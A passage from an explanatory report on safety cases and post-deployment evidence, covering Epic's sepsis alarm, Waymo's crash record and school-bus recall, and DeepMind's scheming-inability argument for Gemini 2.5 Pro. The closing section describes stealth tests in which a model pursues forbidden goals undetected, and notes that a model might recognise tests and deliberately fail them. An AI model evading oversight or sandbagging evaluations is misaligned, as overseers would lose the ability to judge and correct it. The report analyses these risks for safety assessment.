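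Later evidence supports Michigan's result. The 2026 meta-analysis pooled three studies with a combined cohort of 922,754 and found an AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). The entire interval is below the AUROC Epic reported.

### The case a hospital would have needed

Suppose a hospital had written a conditional safety case before switching the alarm on. Its top-level claim might have been that, over the first 12 months, the alarm would flag at least half of the patients who develop sepsis before staff began to test or treat them for it, and that at least one flagged patient in five would have sepsis. (The figures are illustrative.) An AUROC cannot support this claim by itself because it describes how well the model ranks patients and not what happens at a particular threshold. Even with figures for the right threshold, the hospital would have relied on these conditions:

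| | Condition | Outcome for version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ | The hospital sets the threshold within Epic's recommended range | Held at Michigan |
| A₂ | Staff read the alerts and act on the correct ones | Unknown; accuracy studies do not measure it |
| B₁ | Epic's tests and the hospital's doctors mean the same thing by sepsis | **Failed** |
| B₂ | The hospital's patients resemble the patients in Epic's tests | **Failed** |
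| B₃ | Alerts arrive before clinicians already suspect sepsis | **Failed** |

**The definition (B₁).** Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the study's authors accepts Epic's analysis on its own terms but calls billing codes alone an imprecise definition. Hospitals assign these codes for payment, usually after the patient has left, so the codes are a poor guide to the hour when sepsis began, which an early-warning claim depends on.

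Judging alerts against a clinical definition of sepsis can also make them look more timely than they are. Many researchers use Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that requires signs of both infection and organ dysfunction. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey of 153 clinicians, who read vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. An alert could therefore come five hours before the patient met the definition and still be two hours later than the average clinician would have started treatment.

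**The patients (B₂).** The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later comparison of nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. In the 2026 meta-analysis, the heterogeneity index was 99.7%, so nearly all the variation between results reflected real differences between sites rather than chance. A single accuracy figure could not have described all these hospitals, however carefully Epic had measured it.

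**The timing (B₃).** Kamran and colleagues tested this condition directly on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They took the highest score from each stay and progressively removed the scores that came too late to be useful. They treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians already suspected sepsis. In 85% of cases, such an order came before the patient met the sepsis criteria.

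| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The predictive value of 5% in the last row is about what staff would get by flagging patients at random. Part of the explanation is that Version 1 used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who ordered antibiotics for an infection could therefore raise the score and set off an alarm about one they had already recognised.

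The 0.47 may slightly understate the alarm's accuracy. A patient with sepsis often had only a few hours of scores before the first order, whereas a patient who never received such an order had scores for the whole stay and more chances of a high one. The AUROC of a simple comparison model that did not use clinicians' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Doctors also order lactate tests for other reasons, and when Kamran and colleagues counted only antibiotics and fluids as signs of suspicion, the alarm's AUROC was 0.55, still close to chance. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) also found poor performance in two county emergency departments, where the median warning time was zero minutes.

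### The same alarm in a hospital with less sepsis

Differences between patients can also change the predictive value when the model is working exactly as well as before. The formula is:

predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence here is the share of stays that involve sepsis. With Michigan's 2021 sensitivity of 33% and specificity of 83%, 10,000 stays would produce these results:

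| Prevalence | Correct alerts | False alerts | All alerts | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 660 | 1,360 | 2,020 | 33% |
| 6.6% (Michigan) | 218 | 1,588 | 1,806 | 12% |
| 2% | 66 | 1,666 | 1,732 | 4% |

When prevalence drops from 6.6% to 2%, correct alerts fall by 70%, but total alerts fall by only 4%. A manager who monitored only the number of alerts would see almost no change, so the telemetry has to include what happened to the patients.

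In practice, sensitivity and specificity also vary between hospitals, sometimes by enough to reverse this effect. A hospital therefore cannot just combine published values for them with its own prevalence, and has to measure all three itself.

### The revised model

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, and is trained on the Sepsis-3 definition. Epic also lets each hospital tune the model on its own past patients. These changes directly address B₁ and B₂. Currey and Tarabichi published a validation in an emergency department in 2025, and at least three more followed in 2026.

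The largest of these, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), covered 227,091 hospital and emergency department visits at four US health systems. To compare the sites, the researchers chose a threshold for each one that caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
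| Prevalence in the analysis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians' first relevant order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Version 2 outperformed version 1 at every site and stayed well above chance before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, so the timing condition that version 1 failed looks much better supported. But a hospital can't copy another hospital's settings, because a score of 14 at Michigan corresponded to a score of 37 at Emory.

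Epic advises against using scores from the first hour when no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that period. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. The alarm had a sensitivity of 60% among the rest, so it gave a usable warning for only about 42% of all Michigan's sepsis patients.

Staff also have to deal with individual alerts, and an AUROC calculated over a whole stay makes those look more accurate than they are. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) found an AUROC of 0.86 per stay but 0.62 per prediction, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) found that version 2's accuracy and warning time still varied considerably with the definition of sepsis used.

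The results for version 1 are still relevant. Epic told Wong and colleagues that, as of August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used version 1, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2.

### When treatment changes the outcome

Once staff act on an alarm, the hospital's records no longer show what would have happened without it. Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients would develop sepsis without the alarm. The alarm flags 500 patients, including 100 of the 200, so its sensitivity is 50% and its predictive value is 20%. Staff then treat the flagged patients early and prevent sepsis in 30 of them. These 30 never meet the definition of sepsis, so the records count their alerts as false. Preventing these cases therefore lowers the alarm's measured sensitivity to 41% (70 of 170) and its predictive value to 14% (70 of 500).

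Although an alarm's raw accuracy can fall when the alarm helps patients, it can also rise when alerts lead to needless antibiotics. Researchers who apply Sepsis-3 to hospital records infer infection from clinicians' orders for a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. If alerts prompt those orders for 30 flagged patients whose organs are failing for some other reason, the researchers will count them as sepsis cases. Sensitivity then rises to 130 out of 230, or 57%, and the predictive value rises to 26%.

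Wong and colleagues recognise that alerts may have inflated the measured accuracy of version 2. They give two reasons to think the effect was small: recorded sepsis rates did not change significantly after the switch, and version 2 replaced version 1 without any other change to how staff worked. Both are reasonable, but version 1 was already sending alerts when the earlier rates were recorded, so those rates cannot be used to tell how either alarm changed the records compared with no alarm. During the comparison, version 1 ran in the background while version 2 sent the alerts, so any distortion of the records would probably also have favoured version 2.

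### Silent trials, staged introduction and comparison groups

In a **silent trial**, the software scores live patients but staff do not see the scores. The alarm cannot influence treatment, so the hospital can measure its accuracy, alert load and warning time on its own patients under ordinary care. The 2021 Michigan study came close to this by excluding stays that were eligible for alerts. A silent trial can be quick because sepsis is common. Michigan had 2,552 cases in ten and a half months, or about eight a day. At that rate, a trial would collect 300 cases in less than six weeks, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 33% to within about 5 percentage points.

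A silent trial cannot show whether staff would respond to the alerts or whether patients would benefit. It is also much easier to run before launch. Wong and colleagues thought testing both versions silently would have been ideal, but the hospitals already depended on the alarm for patient care.

**Staged introduction** means switching the alarm on in one ward after another, preferably in random order. Comparing wards that have the alarm with those still waiting for it in the same month helps separate its effect from that of a bad flu season or a new antibiotic policy. This can show whether treatment starts sooner and whether patients do better. The results are weak if there are only a few wards or if staff carry new habits from one ward to the next, and no wards are left for comparison once they all have the alarm.

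A randomised comparison group gives the clearest answer. The software scores every patient, but staff see alerts only for a randomly chosen half. The hospital then compares patients whose alerts were shown with patients whose alerts were hidden. It can also measure the software's accuracy in the half without visible alerts, where the alerts have not distorted the figures. Tarabichi, who co-wrote the 2026 study, led a similar randomised trial, published in 2022, that tested whether sepsis alerts in an emergency department led to more timely antibiotic treatment.

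Time to antibiotics is a practical measure because a study needs relatively few patients to detect a change in it. Kamran and colleagues cite work by Burgin and colleagues that found no improvement in this measure with version 1. Deaths are harder to study. A trial would need about 13,500 sepsis patients in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in sepsis mortality from 10% to 9%. The four health systems in the 2026 study had 7,401 in total. A hospital that can measure the alarm's accuracy by itself would still need many partners to show that the alarm saves lives.

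### What regulators ask for after release

In England, DCB0129 applies to the manufacturers of health IT systems and DCB0160 to the organisations that use them. Both require a clinical safety officer and safety documentation, including a clinical safety case. After release, the manufacturer and the hospital must each collect and review reported safety concerns and incidents. Neither standard sets a minimum accuracy that a prediction model must maintain.

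Incident reports are a weak check on an alarm like this one. A nurse may report a frozen screen, but nobody is likely to report that the alarm missed a patient whom a doctor was already treating. Finding out that sensitivity is low requires someone to go through all the sepsis cases and count the ones the alarm missed.

The 2018 versions of both standards were still current in 2026. From 29 June to 11 September that year, NHS England consulted on revising them in its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* (2026). Its focus groups had identified AI governance as a gap and wanted stronger monitoring after launch. The consultation calls the standards mandatory, but NHS England's supporting information says the present duty is to "have regard to" them. Newer legislation allows for a duty to comply, which can extend to IT suppliers, and future revisions will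 probably use it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical software as medical devices. It relaxed its approach in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), but time-critical alarms such as sepsis alerts are still devices, according to the research-training provider CITI Program. The boundary is less clear than before because the FDA removed most of its wording about time-critical decisions but left at least one such passage in place, according to National Law Review.

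Device makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused. The FDA's expectations about continuing accuracy are weaker. Its draft guidance of January 2025 says that manufacturers should generally have a plan for monitoring performance after release (HealthExec, *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*). In spring 2026 the agency still intended to finalise that guidance (MedTech Dive), and in October it listed AI among its guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

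The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes final but nonbinding recommendations that the FDA issued in August 2025 for predetermined change control plans. In such a plan, a manufacturer sets out future changes to a device and the performance that the changed device must achieve, so a form of revalidation is agreed before the change happens.

The FDA is also considering silent trials, though so far only for generative AI. Its August 2026 discussion paper lists "shadow deployment" among the ways to confirm that such a device works in practice, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The paper is not guidance and does not bind the agency. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that more than 1,600 authorised AI devices are available and that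 regulators have no central way to track how they perform. The FDA has hired ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, to develop a surveillance system for devices already in use.

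## Driverless taxis and what operating data can show

A hospital can measure the accuracy of a sepsis alarm within weeks because sepsis is common, but fatal road crashes are so rare that measuring their rate takes years, even with a fleet of thousands of cars. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has published the method behind its safety case and a crash record covering hundreds of millions of miles.

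Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since added San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and other cities. Software does all the driving, but only within stated limits on place, road type and weather. Engineers call these limits the operational design domain. Waymo controls the limits, but it does not control who else is on the road.

### What Waymo argues before launch

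Waymo's top-level claim is that its cars operate with an "absence of unreasonable risk". To support it, Waymo divides up the possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria, and tests every new configuration of software and hardware against them before release. The tests cover the vehicle's architecture (such as its sensors and brakes), its driving behaviour and how the service is run. The safety case has to show that the criteria are sufficient and the test results are credible.

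The claim specifies no harm, probability or period, so no crash figure could directly contradict it. A critic would have to examine the acceptance criteria instead. Waymo has published its method, but not the completed safety case with all its thresholds and results.

Some of the evidence comes from simulation. Waymo reconstructed human drivers' fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the drivers' place. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Waymo also compares its cars with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard, a stricter standard than the average driver. In January 2026, one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica at under 6 mph, causing minor injuries. Waymo said a fully attentive driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (Blad,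 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

These results depend on the bridge condition that simulated people and cars behave like real ones. The Chandler study also includes only crashes that human drivers had, so it cannot reveal a kind of crash that only a driverless car would cause.

After deployment, Waymo uses crash data to check its approval process by seeing whether cars that pass its tests crash less. It does not treat a low crash rate as proof that a new release is safe enough.

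### The crash record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the five areas it analyses. Waymo compares the number of crashes these cars had, regardless of fault, with the number average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
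| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals assume that crashes are independent and that the human rate is exact. The second assumption is reasonable because human drivers cover billions of miles in these areas.

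Waymo calculated the human crash rates from police crash records and official mileage figures. It left out freeways and gave more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. It also raised the human injury crash rate, because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo did not correct the rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so if any human crashes of those kinds went unreported, the true reductions would be larger.

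Independent researchers have reached a similar result with a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read reports of driverless-car crashes and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 Waymo crashes over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate 68% below the human one (95% interval 60% to 75%). Nearly half of the Waymo cars in those crashes were empty, which helps to explain why the rate of injury crashes was even further below the human rate, by 81%. Empty cars do not explain the lower rate of airbag deployments, since Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

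Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent cars. The estimate has also been stable. An earlier Waymo study, which *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises, found 80% fewer injury crashes after only 7.1 million miles.

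Together, these results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes per mile than average drivers on ordinary streets in these cities. Waymo has driven too little on freeways to compare, and these cities rarely get snow, so the results do not support the same claim for either condition. The average driver is also a fairly low standard, because the human figures include people who were drunk or looking at their phones.

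There is much less data for single cities. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta, but the Los Angeles figure has more evidence behind it. *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had no such crashes in Los Angeles when human drivers would have had about 11. By the zero-failure rule, Waymo's rate there is at most about 27% of the human rate, with 95% confidence. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had only about two, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time.

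The total also combines many versions of the software. Suppose a faulty release doubled the rate of injury crashes for four weeks, during which the fleet drove 16 million miles. It would cause about 11 extra crashes, and the overall reduction would fall only from 82% to 81%. The figures for those four weeks alone would show 21 or 22 crashes instead of about 11, which would be a clear warning. Someone therefore has to check each version's results separately.

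### Fatal crashes

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves on deaths. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure rule, showing with 95% confidence that a fleet's rate is no higher takes

3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would need about 12.5 years.

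Waymo has now driven almost exactly that distance, but its cars have been involved in fatal collisions. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* describes three. In two, a human driver or rider struck an empty Waymo from behind. In the other, a human driver hit a pedestrian, whose body struck the side of an empty Waymo. Waymo does not appear to have been at fault in any of them. The pedestrian died in August 2026, so only the other two deaths fall within the 271.3 million miles.

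Teoh and colleagues' data include 4,895 fatal-crash involvements in about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than Kalra and Paddock's partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash, so a collision between two cars counts twice. At this rate, human drivers would have had about six such involvements in 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's true rate were the same, there would still be about a 6% chance of it having two or fewer. The 95% interval for Waymo's rate runs from 96% below the human rate to about 20% above it.

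This is encouraging but not yet conclusive, and Waymo says it has too few miles to test fatal crashes separately. If it still had only three fatal crashes after about 410 million miles, the difference would be statistically significant by the usual standard. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so it could reach that total in 2027. Estimating a death rate to within 20% would take far longer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that it requires 8.8 billion miles, or 44 years at the same pace.

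Leaving out crashes that were not Waymo's fault would reduce its count to zero, but the human figures would need the same treatment, and police records do not provide a rate of fatal crashes by fault that matches Waymo's streets. Inferring a fall in deaths from the 95% fall in crashes that cause serious injury or death requires a bridge condition, that deaths make up about the same share of these crashes for Waymo as for human drivers. This is plausible, because Waymo's cars keep to speed limits and have no drunk drivers, but three crashes are far too few to check it.

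### What a clean record predicts

A record of past miles is useful for a safety case only if it supports a claim about future ones. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), showed how little a clean record supports by itself. Suppose failures occur at a constant but unknown rate λ, and that at the start every value of λ seems equally plausible. After a distance t without a failure, the plausibility of each rate is proportional to e^(−λt), so high rates become unlikely. The chance of a further distance s without a failure is e^(−λs) for any given rate. Averaging over all the rates gives

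P(no failure in the next s) = t / (t + s).

If the period ahead is as long as the failure-free record so far, the probability of getting through it without a failure is one half. A system that has run for a year without a failure therefore has only even odds of getting through another without one. Being 99% sure about the next year would require 99 failure-free years.

If Waymo's cars caused no fatal crash in 271 million miles and will drive another 200 million over the next year, the chance that they will cause none in that year, based on that record alone, is only 271/471, or 58%.

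Littlewood and Strigini wrote about systems such as aircraft controls, which designers sometimes require to fail less than once in a billion hours. They concluded that testing cannot establish such low failure rates and that anyone claiming them has to draw on other evidence. Waymo also has other evidence, including simulations, engineering reviews and a low rate of less serious crashes, but it is hard to decide how much weight to give it.

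### Adding evidence from before launch

Bayesian methods combine a prior belief with new observations. Ordinarily, the assessor must say how plausible every possible failure rate was beforehand, which nobody can do honestly for a new kind of system. Conservative Bayesian inference, developed by researchers at City, University of London, requires only a partial statement, such as "From the tests before launch, I am 90% confident that the rate is at most ε." The method then finds the least favourable set of prior beliefs consistent with that statement and updates it with the new observations.

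Let θ be the prior confidence that the rate is at most ε, and let p be the higher rate that the safety case has to rule out. In the least favourable case, a good system has a rate of exactly ε, so it gains as little credit as possible from a clean record. A bad system has a rate only just above p, so a clean record counts against it as little as possible. After t miles without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most p is then at least

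θe^(−εt) / [θe^(−εt) + (1 − θ)e^(−pt)].

Take p as the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and ε as a tenth of it.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most a tenth of the human rate | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that it is no higher than the human rate |
|---|---|
| 90% | 76 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 10% | 524 million |

Strong prior evidence reduces the required distance to less than a third of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. The distance is longer than 275 million miles when prior evidence is weak, because the Bayesian figure is based on how confident one should be in the claim, not on how rarely a bad system would pass the test, as in the zero-failure rule.

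The result depends heavily on whether the initial 90% confidence is justified. If the evidence before launch supported only 50%, confidence after 76 million clean miles would be 68%, not 95%. Operating data corrects an exaggerated prior only slowly, so reviewers still have to examine the simulations and acceptance criteria.

If the assessor has said only that the rate is probably below ε, a single crash reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, however many miles the fleet has driven. This is because, in the least favourable case, all of the prior confidence is placed on a rate of zero, which one crash rules out. To avoid this, the assessor has to add that the rate cannot be below some small positive number. This is easy to defend for road traffic, where other drivers will always cause some fatal crashes.

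The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, that the failure rate is constant, and that the same system drives the past and future miles in the same conditions. New software, new cities and freeways make that last assumption less plausible, and each would need either revalidation or an argument that the change cannot have made the cars worse.

### Indicators tied to single claims

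Operating data is more useful for testing the lower-level claims in a safety case, where failures are more frequent. A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold over a stated amount of use, such as "at most 2 failures in 10 operations", and is linked to a particular claim or assumption. If the measurement crosses the threshold, engineers know which part of the argument to re-examine.

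In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) connect such indicators to a model of the overall risk. In 2015, they and Habli proposed "dynamic safety cases", in which the argument changes in response to monitoring results. Denney and Pai are mainly concerned with practical drift, where operators gradually relax safeguards to get more out of a system. As long as nothing goes wrong, nobody notices that the risk has risen above the level the regulator approved.

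Denney and Pai's example is an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a camera and a neural network to stay on the centreline of a runway. One safeguard disconnects the network when it can no longer be trusted. The safeguard worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, so they estimate its reliability at 75%. They set the indicator at no more than 2 failures in 10 taxi operations at dusk, on a wet runway, in poor visibility.

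Suppose the operator now lets aircraft stray further before the safeguard acts, so that they clear the runway sooner. Over the next 10 operations there are 4 failures, which breaches the indicator. Adding these results to the earlier tests lowers the estimated reliability to 30/42, or 71%. The failures also suggest that the runway markings are obscured more often than the engineers had assumed. The estimated probability that an aircraft runs off the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, a ratio of 1.49. The risk is still "low" on the coarse scale that aviation safety managers use, so the change is visible only in the ratio. If the operator then delays the emergency braking as well, the probability reaches about 24 in 100,000, which is 15 times the approved level and above the permitted limit, even if no aircraft has left the runway.

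The example shows how to trace a failed safeguard through to the overall risk, but its threshold would not work well in practice. Even if the safeguard's failure rate stayed at the 25% seen in the flight tests, 3 or more failures would occur in 10 operations about 47% of the time. Engineers would soon learn to ignore such an alarm. A limit of 33 failures in 100 operations would give a false alarm only about 3% of the time and would catch a rise in the failure rate to 40% about nine times in ten, but it would take longer to give a result. Whoever sets an indicator has to balance false alarms against missed increases, and the safety case should record that choice.

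### The school-bus recall

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so. According to the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA's) *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus sometimes drove on before its signals ended.

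NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, after an incident in Georgia. Waymo updated its software on 17 November and said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios (*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). A week later, an NHTSA official wrote to Waymo about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented, and asked whether the company would stop driving at the times when buses pick up and drop off children, as the district had requested (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo refused. On 10 December it filed a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

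CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported in January 2026 that at least four more incidents had occurred in Austin since the update. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, examined one from 12 January. The car stopped for the bus and sent a question to a remote worker, who wrongly answered "No". The car then drove past the bus. Audacy reported another incident on 25 March.

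On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the update, and that Waymo reports no citations since March.

Waymo's overall crash figures improved during this period. Its published figures showed a 92% reduction in serious-injury crashes through December 2025 and a 95% reduction through June 2026. Waymo said in January that none of the school-bus incidents had involved a collision, so none of them entered the crash statistics. A fleet can therefore have an excellent crash record while breaking a rule that protects children, and the record won't show the violations until a child is hurt.

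The later incidents show that the update did not solve the problem, though it may still have reduced the risk. Waymo drove more than a third of its total mileage in the first half of 2026, so most incidents could fall after the update even if each encounter with a bus had become safer. The incidents also do not show how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers. Waymo's safety chief pointed out that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year, but there are vastly more human drivers than Waymo cars. A fair comparison needs the number of times each group encountered a stopped bus.

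Indicators for the separate parts of the claim would have been more informative. Waymo could have used a set like this:

| Claim | Indicator |
|---|---|
| The car recognises a stopped school bus and its signals | Missed buses per 10,000 encounters, from a review of recorded video |
| The car stays stopped until the signals end | Early departures per 10,000 stops |
| Remote workers answer questions about buses correctly | Wrong answers per 1,000 questions, checked against video |
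| The service as a whole obeys the law | Illegal passes recorded by the buses' own cameras |

The incident of 12 January would have been evidence against the claim about remote workers, and a software update that stopped cars from setting off too early could not have prevented it. The cameras on the buses are valuable because they do not depend on the car, which may leave no record of meeting a bus it failed to recognise.

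These claims are also quick to test. Waymo said its cars met thousands of school buses a week. At 2,000 encounters a week, four weeks without a violation would have shown, with 95% confidence, that the violation rate was below about 1 in 2,700 encounters. Waymo could have made that result a condition for driving during school hours and announced the condition before the update.

Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety specialist, asks in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* what criteria a company should use to suspend service when its cars demonstrably break traffic rules. The Arizona Daily Star's *Data* reports that Waymo did pause freeway service in Phoenix and other cities in May 2026 to fix a different fault, in how its cars handled construction sites, although federal data showed no such incidents in Phoenix. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars that might drive past ramp closures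 into construction zones (Miller 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Both decisions may have been reasonable, but a safety case with thresholds agreed in advance would have let outsiders judge whether Waymo was consistent.

### What regulators require

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no federal agency has to approve a safety case before a driverless taxi service opens. NHTSA relies on reports from companies and on its power to investigate defects and require recalls. Since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving, but not how many miles their vehicles drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but most of its competitors don't, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates.

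Changes in reporting rules can also look like changes in safety. Waymo reported about 57 crashes per million miles in 2023 and fewer than 6 in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times. But NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor contacts in June 2025, so at least part of this drop probably comes from the rule change. Teoh and colleagues had to remove hundreds of duplicate reports and read the rest individually, which they call unsustainable as fleets grow. The president of IIHS says in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system cannot support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

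WP.29, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations, scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a global regulation for automated driving systems. The draft requires a manufacturer to present a safety case and submit its safety management to an audit, and also to monitor its vehicles in service and report what it finds. An earlier and narrower UN rule, Regulation 157, has applied a similar combination of audit and reporting to automated lane keeping since 2021.

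The draft takes two legal forms because countries belong to different treaties. Under a 1958 agreement, whose members include European countries and Japan, authorities approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. The United States belongs only to a 1998 agreement, which lets each country decide whether to write a global rule into its own law. Even if WP.29 adopts the text, Waymo would not have to submit its safety case to NHTSA unless the United States changed its rules.

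## Gemini 2.5 Pro and the step from test scores to deployment

Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers because serious crashes are common enough to count. There is no comparable record of severe harm from AI models scheming, and collecting one would mean waiting for that harm to happen. Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore relies on tests. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong and colleagues at the company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming because it lacked the abilities needed to do so. The RobotCorp team later tried to reuse this argument.

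Safety researchers call this an inability argument. Its main attraction is that it doesn't require knowing the model's goals, since a model with bad goals is still harmless if it cannot act on them.

### Why lacking one ability would be enough

The argument concerns two abilities. Stealth is the ability to get round basic oversight without anyone noticing. Situational awareness is the ability to work out relevant details of one's own setting, such as which tools and permissions one has, and to use them. As *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* sets it out, the case has two premises:

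- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth, or it lacks sufficient situational awareness.

If both premises are true, the model cannot cause severe harm. But the top-level claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", is broader than the supporting reasoning, which covers only harm from scheming.

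Google has to be right about only one of the two abilities, but how much margin of safety this gives depends on whether both test results could be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has enough stealth despite its test results, and a 10% chance that it has enough situational awareness. If those doubts are independent, the chance that it has both is 1%. But a model that recognised the tests and failed them on purpose would make both sets of results misleading, and the chance could be as high as 10%. Two safety checks that miss the same fault have the same problem, but it is worse here because recognising a test is itself a kind of situational awareness.

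### What Google tested

Google's technical report on the model, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes both sets of tests. In the five stealth challenges, the model had to pursue a forbidden or harmful goal without raising suspicion, and the testers compared its scores with those of people who did the same tasks. In one, it worked in customer support and could close more tickets by breaking company rules if the overseer did not notice. The 11 awareness challenges tested whether the model could reason about itself as a program running in a particular environment, such as by noticing that one of its settings was preventing it from finishing a task.

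The model had 50 attempts at each challenge, with software that prompted it to reason step by step and reflect on its work. It solved two of the five stealth challenges and two of the 11 awareness challenges. Google calls the stealth results moderate and the awareness results poor. The model succeeded about 44% of the time in one stealth challenge and about 35% in another, similar to the human scores.

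Gemini 2.5 Pro never succeeded in eight of the awareness challenges. By the zero-failure rule, counting successes instead of failures, 50 unsuccessful attempts show with 95% confidence that its success rate is below about 6%. A model with a true success rate of 1% would fail 50 times in a row about 60% of the time, yet it would succeed in about ten of 1,000 similar situations at work. The tests are therefore much better evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro is unreliable at these tasks than that it would never succeed at them.

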